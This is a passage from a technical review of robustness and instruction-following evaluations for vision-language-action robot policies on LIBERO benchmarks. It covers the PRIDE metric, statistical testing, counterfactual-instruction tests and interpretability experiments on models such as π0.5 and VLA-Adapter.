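- A policy that fails only with the most distant paraphrase scores (0.05 + 0.25 + 0.35) ÷ 1.20 = 54%.
- A policy that fails only with the closest one scores (0.25 + 0.35 + 0.55) ÷ 1.20 = 96%.

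In general, with success measured from 0 to 1,

PRIDE ÷ 100 = success rate + covariance(y, PD) ÷ mean PD.

PRIDE is lower than the success rate when an agent fails more often on more distant paraphrases, and equal to it when failure and distance are not linearly correlated. All seven configurations in LIBERO-Para had a PRIDE score below their success rate.

| Model | Success rate (%) | PRIDE | Gap in points | Gap relative to success rate (%) |
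|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| π0.5 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal only | 64.7 | 58.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 63.7 | 56.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| X-VLA | 62.1 | 52.7 | 9.4 | 15.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 46.3 | 36.1 | 10.2 | 22.0 |
| π0.5 with a frozen backbone | 39.1 | 32.0 | 7.1 | 18.2 |

Kim and colleagues call the relative gap, which ranges from 8.4% to 22.0%, the success rate's "overestimation" of robustness. The term is accurate only if PRIDE's weights are correct. Dividing by the success rate also makes weak models look worse. For example, the frozen π0.5 has almost the same gap in points as Xiaomi-Robotics-0 but twice the relative gap.

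PRIDE ranks the seven configurations in the same order as success rate, but it can change the order when two models are close. Yin and Zhang claimed a record for their modified π0.5 because it scored 70.4 on PRIDE, compared with 69.2 for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, although the modified π0.5 had a success rate 0.4 points lower. CoBoVLA later scored 78.5 on PRIDE, only 2.6 points below its success rate, probably because training on other paraphrases made a paraphrase's distance from the original instruction matter less.

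### Whether distant wordings should count for more

PRIDE's weights depend only on the text, not on how often people use each wording, and "Is the range hot yet?" counts eleven times as much as "carefully turn on the stove". Suppose 70% of a household's requests resemble "carefully turn on the stove", 25% resemble "turn on the range" and 5% resemble the question. With the success rates in the table of paraphrases above, the robot would do what the household wanted 83% of the time. Counting the three wordings equally gives 65%, and PRIDE's weights give 49%. A developer could estimate a household's real shares by recording what users say.

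The plain average on LIBERO-Para has a similar weakness. Because the benchmark covers its types of paraphrase about equally, an indirect question with a renamed object counts about as much as a simple synonym. This balance helps identify which types cause trouble, but makes the average a poor predictor of a robot's success in a home.

The case for PRIDE is that nobody yet knows how people will talk to household robots, and rare phrasings may show whether a policy understands a request or has only learned a few similar sentences. For PRIDE to serve that purpose, greater distance should at least predict greater difficulty. Across the types of paraphrase in LIBERO-Para, the correlation between average distance and average success ranged from −0.67 to −0.88, depending on the model. These correlations are strong, but each data point averages about 100 paraphrases, which removes most of the variation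 between individual sentences.

Distance predicts the effect of a single paraphrase much less well. Li and colleagues compared 210 paraphrases individually. For the original OpenVLA, paraphrases closer to the original wording reduced success less, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.47 depending on the similarity measure. The relationship was weak for OpenVLA-OFT and absent for π0.5. Their paraphrases kept the object names, which excludes the kind of change that reduces success most on LIBERO-Para. Still, text distance seems to be a less reliable measure of difficulty for stronger policies. When Watts and Cui changed "Pepsi" to "pepsi", π0's success rate shifted by 44 points, though PRIDE would give such a small edit hardly any weight.

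All seven scores fall as α rises, because renamed objects cause more failures than rearranged sentences. Once α reaches 0.9, X-VLA overtakes the OpenVLA-OFT model trained on four suites. PRIDE is most useful alongside the ordinary success rate, where it can indicate whether failures are concentrated among paraphrases further from the original instruction.

### Why 4,092 paraphrases are not 4,092 independent tests

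LIBERO-Para's size suggests great precision. If a policy succeeds in 70% of 4,092 independent rollouts, the usual 95% confidence interval is

±1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 4,092) = ±1.4 percentage points.

But the paraphrases cover only ten tasks, and success varies a lot between them. If the policy has trouble placing a bottle on a rack, it will have trouble with all 413 ways of asking for it. Suppose the success rates of the ten tasks have a standard deviation of 15 points. Treating each task as one observation gives

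±2.26 × 15 ÷ √10 = ±10.7 percentage points,

where 2.26 replaces 1.96 because ten observations give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval is nearly eight times as wide. For estimating success on similar tasks in general, the 4,092 rollouts are worth about as much as 93 independent ones.

The assumed standard deviation of 15 points is realistic, since CoBoVLA's success rates on the ten tasks have a standard deviation of 13 points. That gives an interval of about ±9 points, compared with ±1.2 if every rollout is treated as independent. Running each paraphrase five times, as Kim and colleagues did, narrows the rollout-based interval to about ±0.6 points but adds no tasks. They report averages over the five runs without standard deviations.

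The appropriate interval depends on the claim. A developer who cares only about these ten tasks can treat them as fixed and ignore the uncertainty about other tasks. Even then, the rollouts are not independent, because paraphrases share words. For example, CoBoVLA's 32 misreadings of "sideboard" are better described as one error than as 32. For claims about household tasks in general, ±11 points may be too narrow, because LIBERO's tasks are not a random sample of what people want done.

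A bootstrap can account for shared tasks by resampling them. Thousands of times, the researcher draws ten tasks at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Yin and Zhang resample tasks for this reason. Li and colleagues mainly resample rollouts but also report intervals from resampling tasks, and the choice can change a conclusion. One of their methods for choosing among paraphrases raised the original OpenVLA's success by 10 points. The interval was 3.2 to 16.8 points when they resampled only rollouts, and −1.6 to 22.0 when they resampled tasks too. The second interval includes zero, so the method may not help on other tasks. The large losses from paraphrasing itself remained clear under both kinds of resampling.

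### Comparing two policies on the same layouts

A comparison of two policies is more precise when both are tested on the same starting layouts with the same instructions, because an awkwardly placed bowl then affects both equally. McNemar's test uses only the cases in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. If the policies are equally good, each should succeed in about half of these cases.

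Suppose policy A succeeds on 80 of 100 layouts and policy B on 70. If A succeeded on 12 layouts where B failed, and B succeeded on 2 where A failed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If those counts were 22 and 12, the success rates would be the same, but the probability would be 12%. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper publishes only the two success rates.

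The same policy can produce different results even on the same layouts. When Li and colleagues ran one version of OpenVLA-OFT twice on 500 starting states, 4% of the outcomes changed because of small numerical differences in the computation. They estimated that the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 2.6 points. Many published improvements on LIBERO's standard suites are smaller than that.

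Watts and Cui use a sign-flip test, which works with success rates as well as single outcomes. For each instruction, they calculate the difference between two conditions over the same layouts. If the conditions were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. They flip the signs at random 20,000 times and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. More layouts make each difference more precise but do not increase the sample size, which is the number of instructions. Using instructions as the sample is sounder than using rollouts, but their 363 phrases from people describe only 12 tasks, so the phrases are not fully independent either.

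The same test can use tasks as the unit, and Arora and colleagues publish enough detail to try it. With the original instructions, CoBoVLA succeeded in 91.4% of 500 rollouts and SmolVLA in 82.8%. Arora and colleagues treat the rollouts as independent and get a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference. But almost half of CoBoVLA's net advantage comes from one task, putting the bowl in the drawer, and SmolVLA did better on two others. Flipping the signs of the ten task differences gives a p-value of about 0.09. CoBoVLA is clearly better on this set of tasks, but it is less certain that it would be better on others.

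Its advantage on paraphrases is much better supported, even with only ten tasks, because the difference was consistent. On a subset of 200 paraphrases, it beat a SmolVLA trained on the same paraphrase data in all ten tasks. If the two were equally good, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 0.2%.

Pairing also requires the other settings to match. Policies usually plan several movements at once, and researchers choose how many the robot carries out before it looks again. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* reports that changing this number from each model's default to ten raised the standard LIBERO scores of five of the six models. Differences in set-up, rather than in the policy, may also explain why SmolVLA scored 92% in Yin and Zhang's tests and 83% in Arora and colleagues', with the same original instructions and starting states.

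### First success and final state

The definition of success for a single rollout also varies. LIBERO counts a task as complete if its conditions hold at any moment before the time limit. In their SIMPLER tests, Watts and Cui check the state at the 60th frame. A robot that puts a carrot on a plate and then knocks it off before the 60th frame would pass under LIBERO's rule but fail under Watts and Cui's.

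Under first success, a robot that misunderstands the request can still pass by moving things around until the right condition happens to hold. Checking the final state is closer to what a user cares about, but it can penalise a robot that did the task correctly and then kept acting. When Watts and Cui recalculated their results with first success, the scores of all the methods they compared rose by similar amounts, and none of their conclusions changed.

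The rule matters more when a request has several parts. Arora and colleagues gave CoBoVLA instructions that combined two tasks and counted a rollout as a success only if both results held at the end. It succeeded in 48.8% of 160 rollouts. In another 22, it completed the first task and then undid it during the second, usually by closing a drawer it had just opened. A rule that credited each task as soon as it was completed could have counted some of these as successes.

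## Tests of whether the robot uses the instruction at all

A policy can pass many paraphrase tests without using its instructions. To find out whether a robot uses them, researchers have to remove the instructions, replace them with nonsense or ask for something else in the same scene. These tests are easy to get wrong, and a software fault distorted the results of one of the best-known ones.

### The fault in LIBERO-PRO

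In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions in the four main LIBERO suites, and the policies seemed to perform well. In a separate demonstration, the researchers replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The arm moved almost exactly as before and still picked up the salad dressing. They concluded that the policies were reproducing a memorized movement based on how the scene looked.

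LIBERO-PRO stores each changed instruction inside a task file. Chen and colleagues explain that the released evaluation code instead read the instruction from the file's name, which still had the original wording. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. In the paraphrase test, the policy received the same sentence as in training, so its high score doesn't show whether it can handle paraphrases. The fault also invalidated a test in which the instruction was changed to a different task. The policy received the original instruction while the simulator checked for the new task's result, so even a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed.

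Chen and colleagues corrected the delivery and tested π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. Each cell gives the two models' success rates (%) in that order, each measured over 500 rollouts.

| Suite | Original | Reworded | New appearance | Objects swapped | Different task requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98 / 94 | 98 / 89 | 98 / 93 | 47 / 1 | 53 / 51 |
| Object | 99 / 96 | 99 / 98 | 94 / 86 | 18 / 0 | 11 / 9 |
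| Goal | 96 / 94 | 95 / 94 | 89 / 76 | 34 / 2 | 21 / 10 |
| Long | 92 / 89 | 91 / 88 | 67 / 55 | 9 / 0 | 17 / 10 |

The claim about rewording still holds for these two policies, since neither lost more than five points in any suite. LIBERO-PRO's paraphrases are probably mild, because π0.5 scored only about 71% on LIBERO-Para's rewordings of the same Goal tasks. The claim about different tasks needs more revision, because success is low but well above the near-total collapse that Zhou and colleagues reported. The new tasks were also feasible. A script given the corrected instruction and the location of every object completed 90 of 100 rollouts in the Object suite, where π0.5 succeeded in 11%.

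The demonstration with nonsense instructions is now doubtful. If those instructions went through the same code, the policy never received them. Even if it did, the demonstration covered only one task from the Object suite, where the layout is enough to identify the task.

LIBERO-PRO's tests of new appearances and moved objects kept the original instructions, so the fault doesn't affect them. But Chen and colleagues found that appearance had a much larger effect on the Long suite, where π0.5 succeeded in 67% of rollouts, compared with 92% in the original experiment.

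### Removing the instruction

Results from blank instructions are better evidence than the salad dressing example. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports how three policies performed on LIBERO without any instruction. With instructions, all three averaged between 94% and 97%.

| Success without an instruction (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
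| π0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

On Goal, whose ten tasks share a scene, no policy's success rate was much above 10%. More generally, according to *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026), a policy that ignores language can succeed at most 1/k of the time when k tasks share a scene. Fei and colleagues reported that a blank instruction significantly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on Long, which is hard to reconcile with this limit.

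High success with a blank instruction shows that the policy didn't need the instruction. Low success is harder to interpret, because a blank instruction is also an unfamiliar input that may disrupt the network. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that SmolVLA's success rate on the Object suite fell from 89.2% to zero without an instruction. But a SmolVLA trained for MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, still succeeded 82.0% of the time on MetaWorld's easy tasks. Whether the same model design depends on the instruction can therefore vary with its training data.

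A policy trained without instructions from the start doesn't face unfamiliar input when it is tested without them. *LangForce* (2026) trained such a policy on simulated humanoid data and tested it on 24 tabletop tasks. The policy succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. Because language adds only about three points on this benchmark, success on it is a poor measure of instruction following.

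### Asking for a different task in a familiar scene

*When Vision Overrides Language* also introduced LIBERO-CF, which pairs LIBERO's layouts with instructions for tasks that the fine-tuning demonstrations rarely or never covered in those scenes. It has 50 tasks in four suites. CF-Spatial targets objects that were previously part of the background, CF-Object changes which object to move, CF-Long uses new targets in longer tasks, and CF-OOD uses objects that were absent from fine-tuning.

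The benchmark's grounding rate is similar to the instruction-following rate in the GR-3 trials, except that the gripper must touch the named object, not just approach it. The benchmark also records how often the gripper touches the object from the scene's training task. A robot can touch both objects in one rollout, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the four suites except in the second column.

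| Model | Touched named object, CF-OOD only | Touched named object | Touched training object | Completed requested task | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.0 | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 18.0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 20.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 27.3 | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT carried out the training task in more than three quarters of the rollouts, although the instruction was for a different task. Unfamiliar objects were not the main difficulty, since π0.5 touched the named object more often in CF-OOD (20.7%) than in CF-Object (11.4%), where fine-tuning had included the objects. A low score with unseen objects can therefore reflect a habit of reaching for a different object, even if the policy could have recognised the named one.

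To test this, the researchers removed the training task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the instructions. The average grounding rate of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and their success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Part of the gain may come from having fewer objects to choose from, but the familiar object evidently drew the arm towards it.

The same thing happened with a real arm. The researchers gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When the instruction named the left or right cup, the robot went for the middle one in 15 of 20 attempts. Without any demonstrations, it picked up a Rubik's Cube in 5 of 10 attempts and a basketball in 6 of 10. The policy had more trouble telling identical cups apart by position than finding a new object with a distinctive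 name.

LangGap uses a similar design but sorts its requests by what changes. Hou and Zhao added 59 tasks to LIBERO's 40 main ones, each with the same starting layout as an existing task, and ran 20 rollouts per task. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What the new instruction changes | Tasks | π0.5 success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The object to move | 38 | 29.3 |
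| The destination | 13 | 0.0 |
| Which of two identical bowls to move | 5 | 11.0 |
| The action, to opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7 |

None of the 260 rollouts with new destinations succeeded. In a smaller test by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 did put the object in the new place in 6 of 21 rollouts in the Goal suite, but in the Spatial suite the object went to the original place in all 30 rollouts.

LangGap's comparison between models is less convincing. It gives π0 a success rate of 48.3% on the original tasks, about half the usual figure, so the set-up probably put that model at a disadvantage. LangGap also reports only success, which makes some of its failures ambiguous. On eight tasks that replaced the bowl with a ramekin or a box of cookies, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 160 rollouts. In the others, it may have reached for the bowl, or reached for the right object and failed to pick it up.

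### Training in scenes where the words are necessary

The policies in LIBERO-CF and LangGap were mostly fine-tuned in scenes where they could do without the instruction. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, made the instruction necessary during fine-tuning as well. Their simulated benchmark has 75 training tasks but only six starting scenes, so each scene allows many tasks. They measure this with scene entropy,

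H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s),

where p(s) is the share of demonstrations that begin in scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. The result, in bits, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the task after looking at the scene. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, a scene with 16 tasks needs log₂ 16 = 4 questions and a scene with one task needs none. RoboFollow averages 3.78 bits. LIBERO's Goal suite has 3.32, but Spatial and Object have zero and Long has 0.20, for an average of 0.88.

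Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on these scenes, then tested them with the objects rearranged, the task described in new combinations of familiar words, or both. All the required movements had appeared in training. Their Intent Score gives credit for attempting the right action at each stage, even if the arm then fails to complete it. The table gives π0.5's Intent Scores (%).

| Type of task | As in training | Objects rearranged | New combination of words | Both |
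|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Object properties | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Route and orientation | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Conditions, order and negation | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 |
| Average without an instruction | 14.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 |

π0.5 clearly uses the instruction in these scenes. Its average score in the training conditions was 92% with instructions and 15% without them. OpenVLA-OFT, which can complete most of LIBERO without instructions, averaged only 17.5% in the training conditions.

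π0.5 used the words in its instructions but did not reliably follow new combinations of them. In one example, "rightmost cube" becomes "red cube", which is a nuisance change because both phrases refer to the same cube in the same place. The published examples of new wording for spatial relations and routes are also nuisance changes. Yet for object properties and routes, new wording lowered the score more than rearranging the objects did.

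A small trial with a real robot gave a similar result. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with eight instructions from training and in 6 of 40 with eight held-out instructions about the same objects. Guo and colleagues caution that the two sets were not matched pairs and mixed picking up and stacking in different proportions. With the training instructions, the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at picking up but only 6 of 20 at stacking, so it would do worse on a held-out set with more stacking even if the wording caused no trouble. The simulated results are much stronger evidence.

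### What π0.5 does when it fails

Chen and colleagues examined what the robot did instead of the requested task. They changed LIBERO scenes or instructions, and an annotator compared π0.5's behavior in 381 videos with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks from training.

| Suite | Original task | Another training task | Mixture of tasks | Changed request | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
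| Goal | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In 69% of the rollouts, the robot performed the original task, another training task or a mixture. It followed the changed request, at least approximately, in 27%, and its movement became unrecognisable in 4%. GR00T-N1.7 had a similar pattern, with 73%, 14% and 13% respectively.

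The labels seem fairly reliable. A second annotator labelled 117 of the videos and agreed with the first about whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them. For the Goal suite, a program that matched each path to the nearest demonstration gave the same label as the human in 87 of 99 usable cases.

The percentages depend heavily on which changes the researchers chose. In 90 rollouts, they moved the target 10 cm or described the bowl's location differently, and the familiar behaviour could still succeed. In the other 291, the robot followed a familiar behaviour 87% of the time and the changed request only 10% of the time. The 10% figure is a better guide to how π0.5 responds when it has to do something different.

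The Object suite shows that π0.5 was still using the robot's cameras and wasn't merely replaying fixed coordinates. When another object took the target's usual place, the robot usually picked up that object instead. In nine rollouts, the researchers also moved the replacement by 10 cm, and the arm followed it to the new position every time.

### Two explanations

*When Vision Overrides Language* attributes these failures to what the robot sees. A scene that always appeared with one task in training triggers that task, and the instruction has too little influence to prevent it. The blank-instruction results support this explanation, as does the improvement when the familiar object is no longer in the scene.

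Chen and colleagues argue that the robot often does use the words, but matches them to the wrong familiar behaviour. Their best evidence is from Goal, where they changed several parts of an instruction at once and π0.5 carried out another training task in 21 of 30 rollouts and the original task in 7. A policy that ignored the instruction should not have switched tasks. CoBoVLA's misreadings on LIBERO-Para also fit this account, since they nearly always led it to complete another task.

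Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, also found that language affects the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate movement. Both models reacted strongly to empty instructions and especially to directional words, but much less to abstract rephrasing or the names of absent objects. The models therefore respond to language, although they are insensitive to some changes in meaning.

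Both explanations are probably right, for different scenes. In the Spatial and Long suites, where the layout usually identifies the task, π0.5 switched to another training task in only 9 of 192 rollouts, compared with 44 of 120 in Goal. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since a scene from Long may not contain the objects another task needs. But *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, which tested models with blank and misleading instructions, similarly concluded that those models use the prompt only when the scene leaves the goal unclear.

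Swapping objects can't show whether the robot uses the instruction, because the instruction and the general layout both favour the old movement. A more decisive test would use one scene with two well-practised tasks and an instruction for a third. If changing the wording of that instruction changed which practised task the robot performed, the robot would be using the words to select a familiar behaviour.

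### Reporting the two kinds of change separately

Whichever explanation applies, an average over all kinds of change is misleading. In the corrected LIBERO-PRO results, π0.5 averages 91% on the two nuisance changes (rewording and new appearance) and 26% on the two counterfactual ones (swapped objects and different tasks), so the combined average of 59% is far from its performance on either kind.

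Evaluations should therefore report nuisance and counterfactual changes separately, as Chen and colleagues do, because success rates under the two can differ widely. In their trial with a real arm, they trained π0.5 on 400 demonstrations in a single layout. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts when they changed "pick up" to "pick" and "put it in" to "place it into", but in only 4 of 20 when they swapped the positions of two cans.

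Developers who report a counterfactual score should also state how many tasks share each scene, so that readers know what a policy could score by ignoring the instruction. They should check that each new task is physically possible and record which object the robot touched.

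## What the training objective permits, and what happens inside the models

Chen and colleagues also offer a reason why a robot might fall back on a familiar task. They argue that a policy that only matches the instruction to a task from training fits ordinary fine-tuning data as well as one that finds the named object in the scene. This argument concerns what training allows. To find out what trained models do, several research groups have changed the numbers inside a model and watched how its movements changed.

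### Grounded and lookup policies

A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, finds it in the current scene and moves accordingly. For a scene s, an instruction ℓ and a movement a,

P(a | s, ℓ) = P(a | g(s, r(ℓ))).

The vertical bar means "given". The term r(ℓ) is the object the instruction refers to, such as the bowl, and g finds that object in the scene.

A lookup policy compares the instruction with those from training, picks the closest and performs the movement that went with it:

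P(a | s, ℓ) = P(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) is the j that minimises d(f(ℓ), f(ℓⱼ)).

The training instructions are ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, f turns an instruction into a vector, and d measures the distance between two vectors. The scene does not appear on the right-hand side. Chen and colleagues intend this as an idealisation and do not assume that a real VLA contains a table of instructions.

The table shows how a pure lookup policy would respond to each kind of change.

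| Change | Closest training instruction | Required movement | Would lookup succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase closest to its own canonical instruction | Same | Same | Yes |
| New appearance | Same | Same | Yes |
| Paraphrase closest to another task's instruction | Different | Same | No |
| Two objects trade places | Same | Different | No |
| Request for a task absent from training | Same or different | Different | No |

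Chen and colleagues describe all of these cases except the third, which follows from the same definition. The third case resembles CoBoVLA's errors with "sideboard", when the robot put the bowl on the plate instead of the cabinet.

### Why the loss cannot tell them apart

The argument has four steps:

1. In the fine-tuning data, the instruction identifies the task. Forty LIBERO tasks have forty sentences, so anyone who knows the sentence knows the task.
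2. The demonstrations of a task follow nearly the same route. In the Spatial suite, for example, the arm always approaches the bowl from the same side for a given instruction.
3. Training minimises the squared error between the predicted direction and the demonstrated one. The best possible prediction is the average of the correct directions over all cases that look the same to the network.
4. If the instruction already fixes the movement almost completely, knowing the scene as well hardly changes that average.

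With a₀ for the noise, aₜ for the blend of noise and movement, and E for the average, the best prediction is

E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ] ≈ E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, k(ℓ)].

A grounded policy can compute the left side, and a lookup policy can compute the right side. When the two sides are almost equal, the two policies have almost the same training error.

Suppose a robot learns "put the bowl on the plate" from demonstrations in which the bowl is always 20 cm to the left. Let +1 stand for a reach of 20 cm to the left and −1 for the same reach to the right. In one training step, the noise is 0.4 and t is 0.25, so the blend of noise and movement is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55. The network should predict the movement minus the noise, which is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

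The grounded policy uses the camera image to find the bowl at +1. The lookup policy doesn't need the image, because this instruction always goes with +1. Both can then calculate the answer from the blend:

(1 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.6.

Both policies have zero error, so the loss does not distinguish between them. If someone later puts the bowl on the right, the grounded policy will reach for −1 and the lookup policy will still reach for +1.

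Real demonstrations vary a little, so the scene provides some extra information. Suppose the bowl's position varied by about 2 cm, or 0.1 units. A lookup policy that always aimed for the average position would have a squared error of about 0.01 when the blend is pure noise. If the bowl had been on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, that error would be 1, a hundred times as large. Small variations therefore create only weak training pressure to use the camera, and the network can reduce the error enough by adjusting a familiar reach by a few centimetres. This fits π0.5's behaviour in the Object suite, where it followed objects that had moved by 10 cm but often went for the wrong object.

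### Where the argument stops

A lookup policy is compatible with the demonstrations, but this does not mean that training produces one, because a grounded policy has an equally low error. The policy a network learns depends on other things, such as its starting weights. π0.5 had already learned from a large body of robot data before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO. If it was grounded before fine-tuning, the loss would not have penalised it for staying that way.

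By the same reasoning, a policy could ignore the instruction and use the scene alone to select a familiar movement, since the layout usually identifies the task in every suite except Goal. The argument therefore can't show whether the policy uses the instruction or the scene to select it.

The argument implies that more demonstrations of the same kind should not help much. Chen and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations for the same number of steps. From the smallest amount to the largest, success with swapped objects rose from 54% to 55% on Spatial, 36% to 40% on Goal and 14% to 15% on Long, but fell from 40% to 24% on Object. These results agree with the argument, although they come from one training run per amount and cover only a fourfold range.

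Some models behave much like lookup policies. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, noticed that the targets in the Object suite appear in only two places, the centre of the scene and its top-right corner. Li asked for the cream cheese whenever the target was in the centre and for the alphabet soup whenever it was in the corner, regardless of what the target was. π0 still picked up the target and completed the task 94% of the time, and OpenVLA-OFT did so 99% of the time. When Li moved the targets elsewhere, both models and two other VLAs scored zero. For these models, "cream cheese" seems to have referred roughly to whatever object was in the centre of the scene.

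### Which task the planned movement resembles

If a robot responds to a paraphrase by looking up the nearest familiar instruction, it could pick the wrong one. Yin and Zhang tested how often this happens using 100 camera observations from the start of Goal tasks. For each observation, they recorded the movement a model planned under each canonical instruction and under each of ten paraphrases, one per task. They then checked which canonical instruction gave the movement most similar to each paraphrase's.

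To compare two movements a and b, they subtracted the average movement μ from each, scaled the results to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

D(a, b) = |ā − b̄|, where ā = (a − μ) ÷ |a − μ|.

Picking one of the ten tasks at random would give a correct match 10% of the time. The table also shows how the models performed in full rollouts with the same ten paraphrases.

| Model | Closest to the right task (%) | Effect of a wrong task ÷ effect of a paraphrase | Success, canonical (%) | Success, paraphrase (%) |
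|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 67.5 | 2.8 | 94 | 56 |
| SmolVLA | 51.6 | 1.9 | 92 | 7 |
| π0.5 | 94.1 | 4.1 | 96 | 90 |

All three models did far better than chance, and a request for a different task changed the planned movement more than a paraphrase did. However, the paraphrases were fairly mild, and almost all kept the objects' names, as in "nudge the plate forward to the stove's front edge". New object names cause the largest drops on LIBERO-Para, so the matches might be less accurate for paraphrases that rename objects.

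### Replacing a feature in VLA-Adapter

Activation patching is a way to find where a network goes wrong. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the internal values at one point in the first run into the same point in the second, and check whether the second output changes to match the first. Yin and Zhang did this with VLA-Adapter, whose backbone passes its output to a separate movement network of 24 blocks. While the robot followed a paraphrase, they replaced the instruction feature entering the last block with the one the canonical instruction produced in the same situation. They left the visual features and the information about the robot's position unchanged.

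They measured how far this corrected the planned movement:

recovery = 1 − (distance between patched and canonical movements ÷ distance between paraphrase and canonical movements).

Recovery was 96.8%, and the success rate rose from 60% to 96%. Inserting a feature from another task shifted the movement towards that task. So in VLA-Adapter, almost all of the effect of rewording on the planned movement passes through this one feature.

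Yin and Zhang conclude that the backbone preserves the correct task and that the movement network mishandles it. This test alone can't prove that, because the replacement feature came from the canonical instruction and would supply the correct task even if the backbone had lost it completely when processing the paraphrase. Two further tests are more informative because they don't insert the canonical feature.

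VLA-Adapter's backbone normally processes the instruction together with the current camera image, and a separate route also supplies the image to the movement network. In the fixed-image test, Yin and Zhang paired the instruction with the same dummy image every time and left the separate route unchanged. Success on the whole of LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. Using a fixed natural image instead produced a gain of 7.2 points, about half as large.

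A changing image evidently makes the model's encoding of a paraphrase less reliable. Yin and Zhang call this joint encoding of image and instruction the root cause, but the larger gain from fixing the image was only about 29% of the 51 points that VLA-Adapter loses when the wording changes.

In the direction-removal test, they used eight of the ten Goal tasks to estimate 32 directions in which the features of paraphrases differ consistently from those of canonical instructions. They then removed these directions from the features of the other two tasks, and repeated the procedure until they had tested all ten. If u₁ to u₃₂ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, removing them from a feature h gives

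h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − … − (h · u₃₂)u₃₂.

This nearly halved the gap between the movements planned under the two wordings, from 0.436 to 0.228. Removing 32 random directions left the gap at 0.439. In a separate set of 20 rollouts, successes rose from 11 to 18.

The directions came from other tasks, so they could not have indicated which task to do. The paraphrase's own feature must have contained enough information to identify the task, at least in the rollouts that this change turned from failures into successes. Rewording also seems to shift the features in a similar way across tasks. But twenty rollouts is a small sample, and the remaining half of the gap could have another cause.

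### Swapping one task's internal state for another's

Chen and colleagues studied 45 Goal rollouts in which a changed instruction led π0.5 to carry out a different training task. For each rollout, they compared the representation that the action expert reads from the backbone with the representations for the ten training instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the task the robot carried out in 34 of the 45 cases, while comparing the words alone identified that task in 22. In these failures, the wrong choice was probably present in the backbone's output before the action expert planned a movement.

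To test whether this representation controls the arm, they ran rollouts in the Object suite and, at every planning step, replaced it with one computed from another task's instruction and opening image. The scene and instruction stayed the same. They tested 50 pairs of tasks, four times each, and in every pair the other task's object was present in the scene.

The arm ended up nearer the other task's object than the original task's in 109 of 200 rollouts with π0.5 and 121 of 200 with GR00T-N1.7, but in none of the 200 control rollouts for each model. The swap also prevented both models from completing the original task, which they completed in every control rollout. Neither model completed the other task, which isn't surprising, because the substituted representation did not change as the arm moved.

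Most pairs of tasks gave the same result all four times. For π0.5, 25 pairs always redirected the arm and 21 never did, so the number of independent observations is closer to 50 than 200. Li's finding about the two target positions may explain some of the failures. If both tasks' targets were in the same place in training, a representation that encoded the place instead of the object would have sent the arm to the original object. Sorting the pairs by position would test this.

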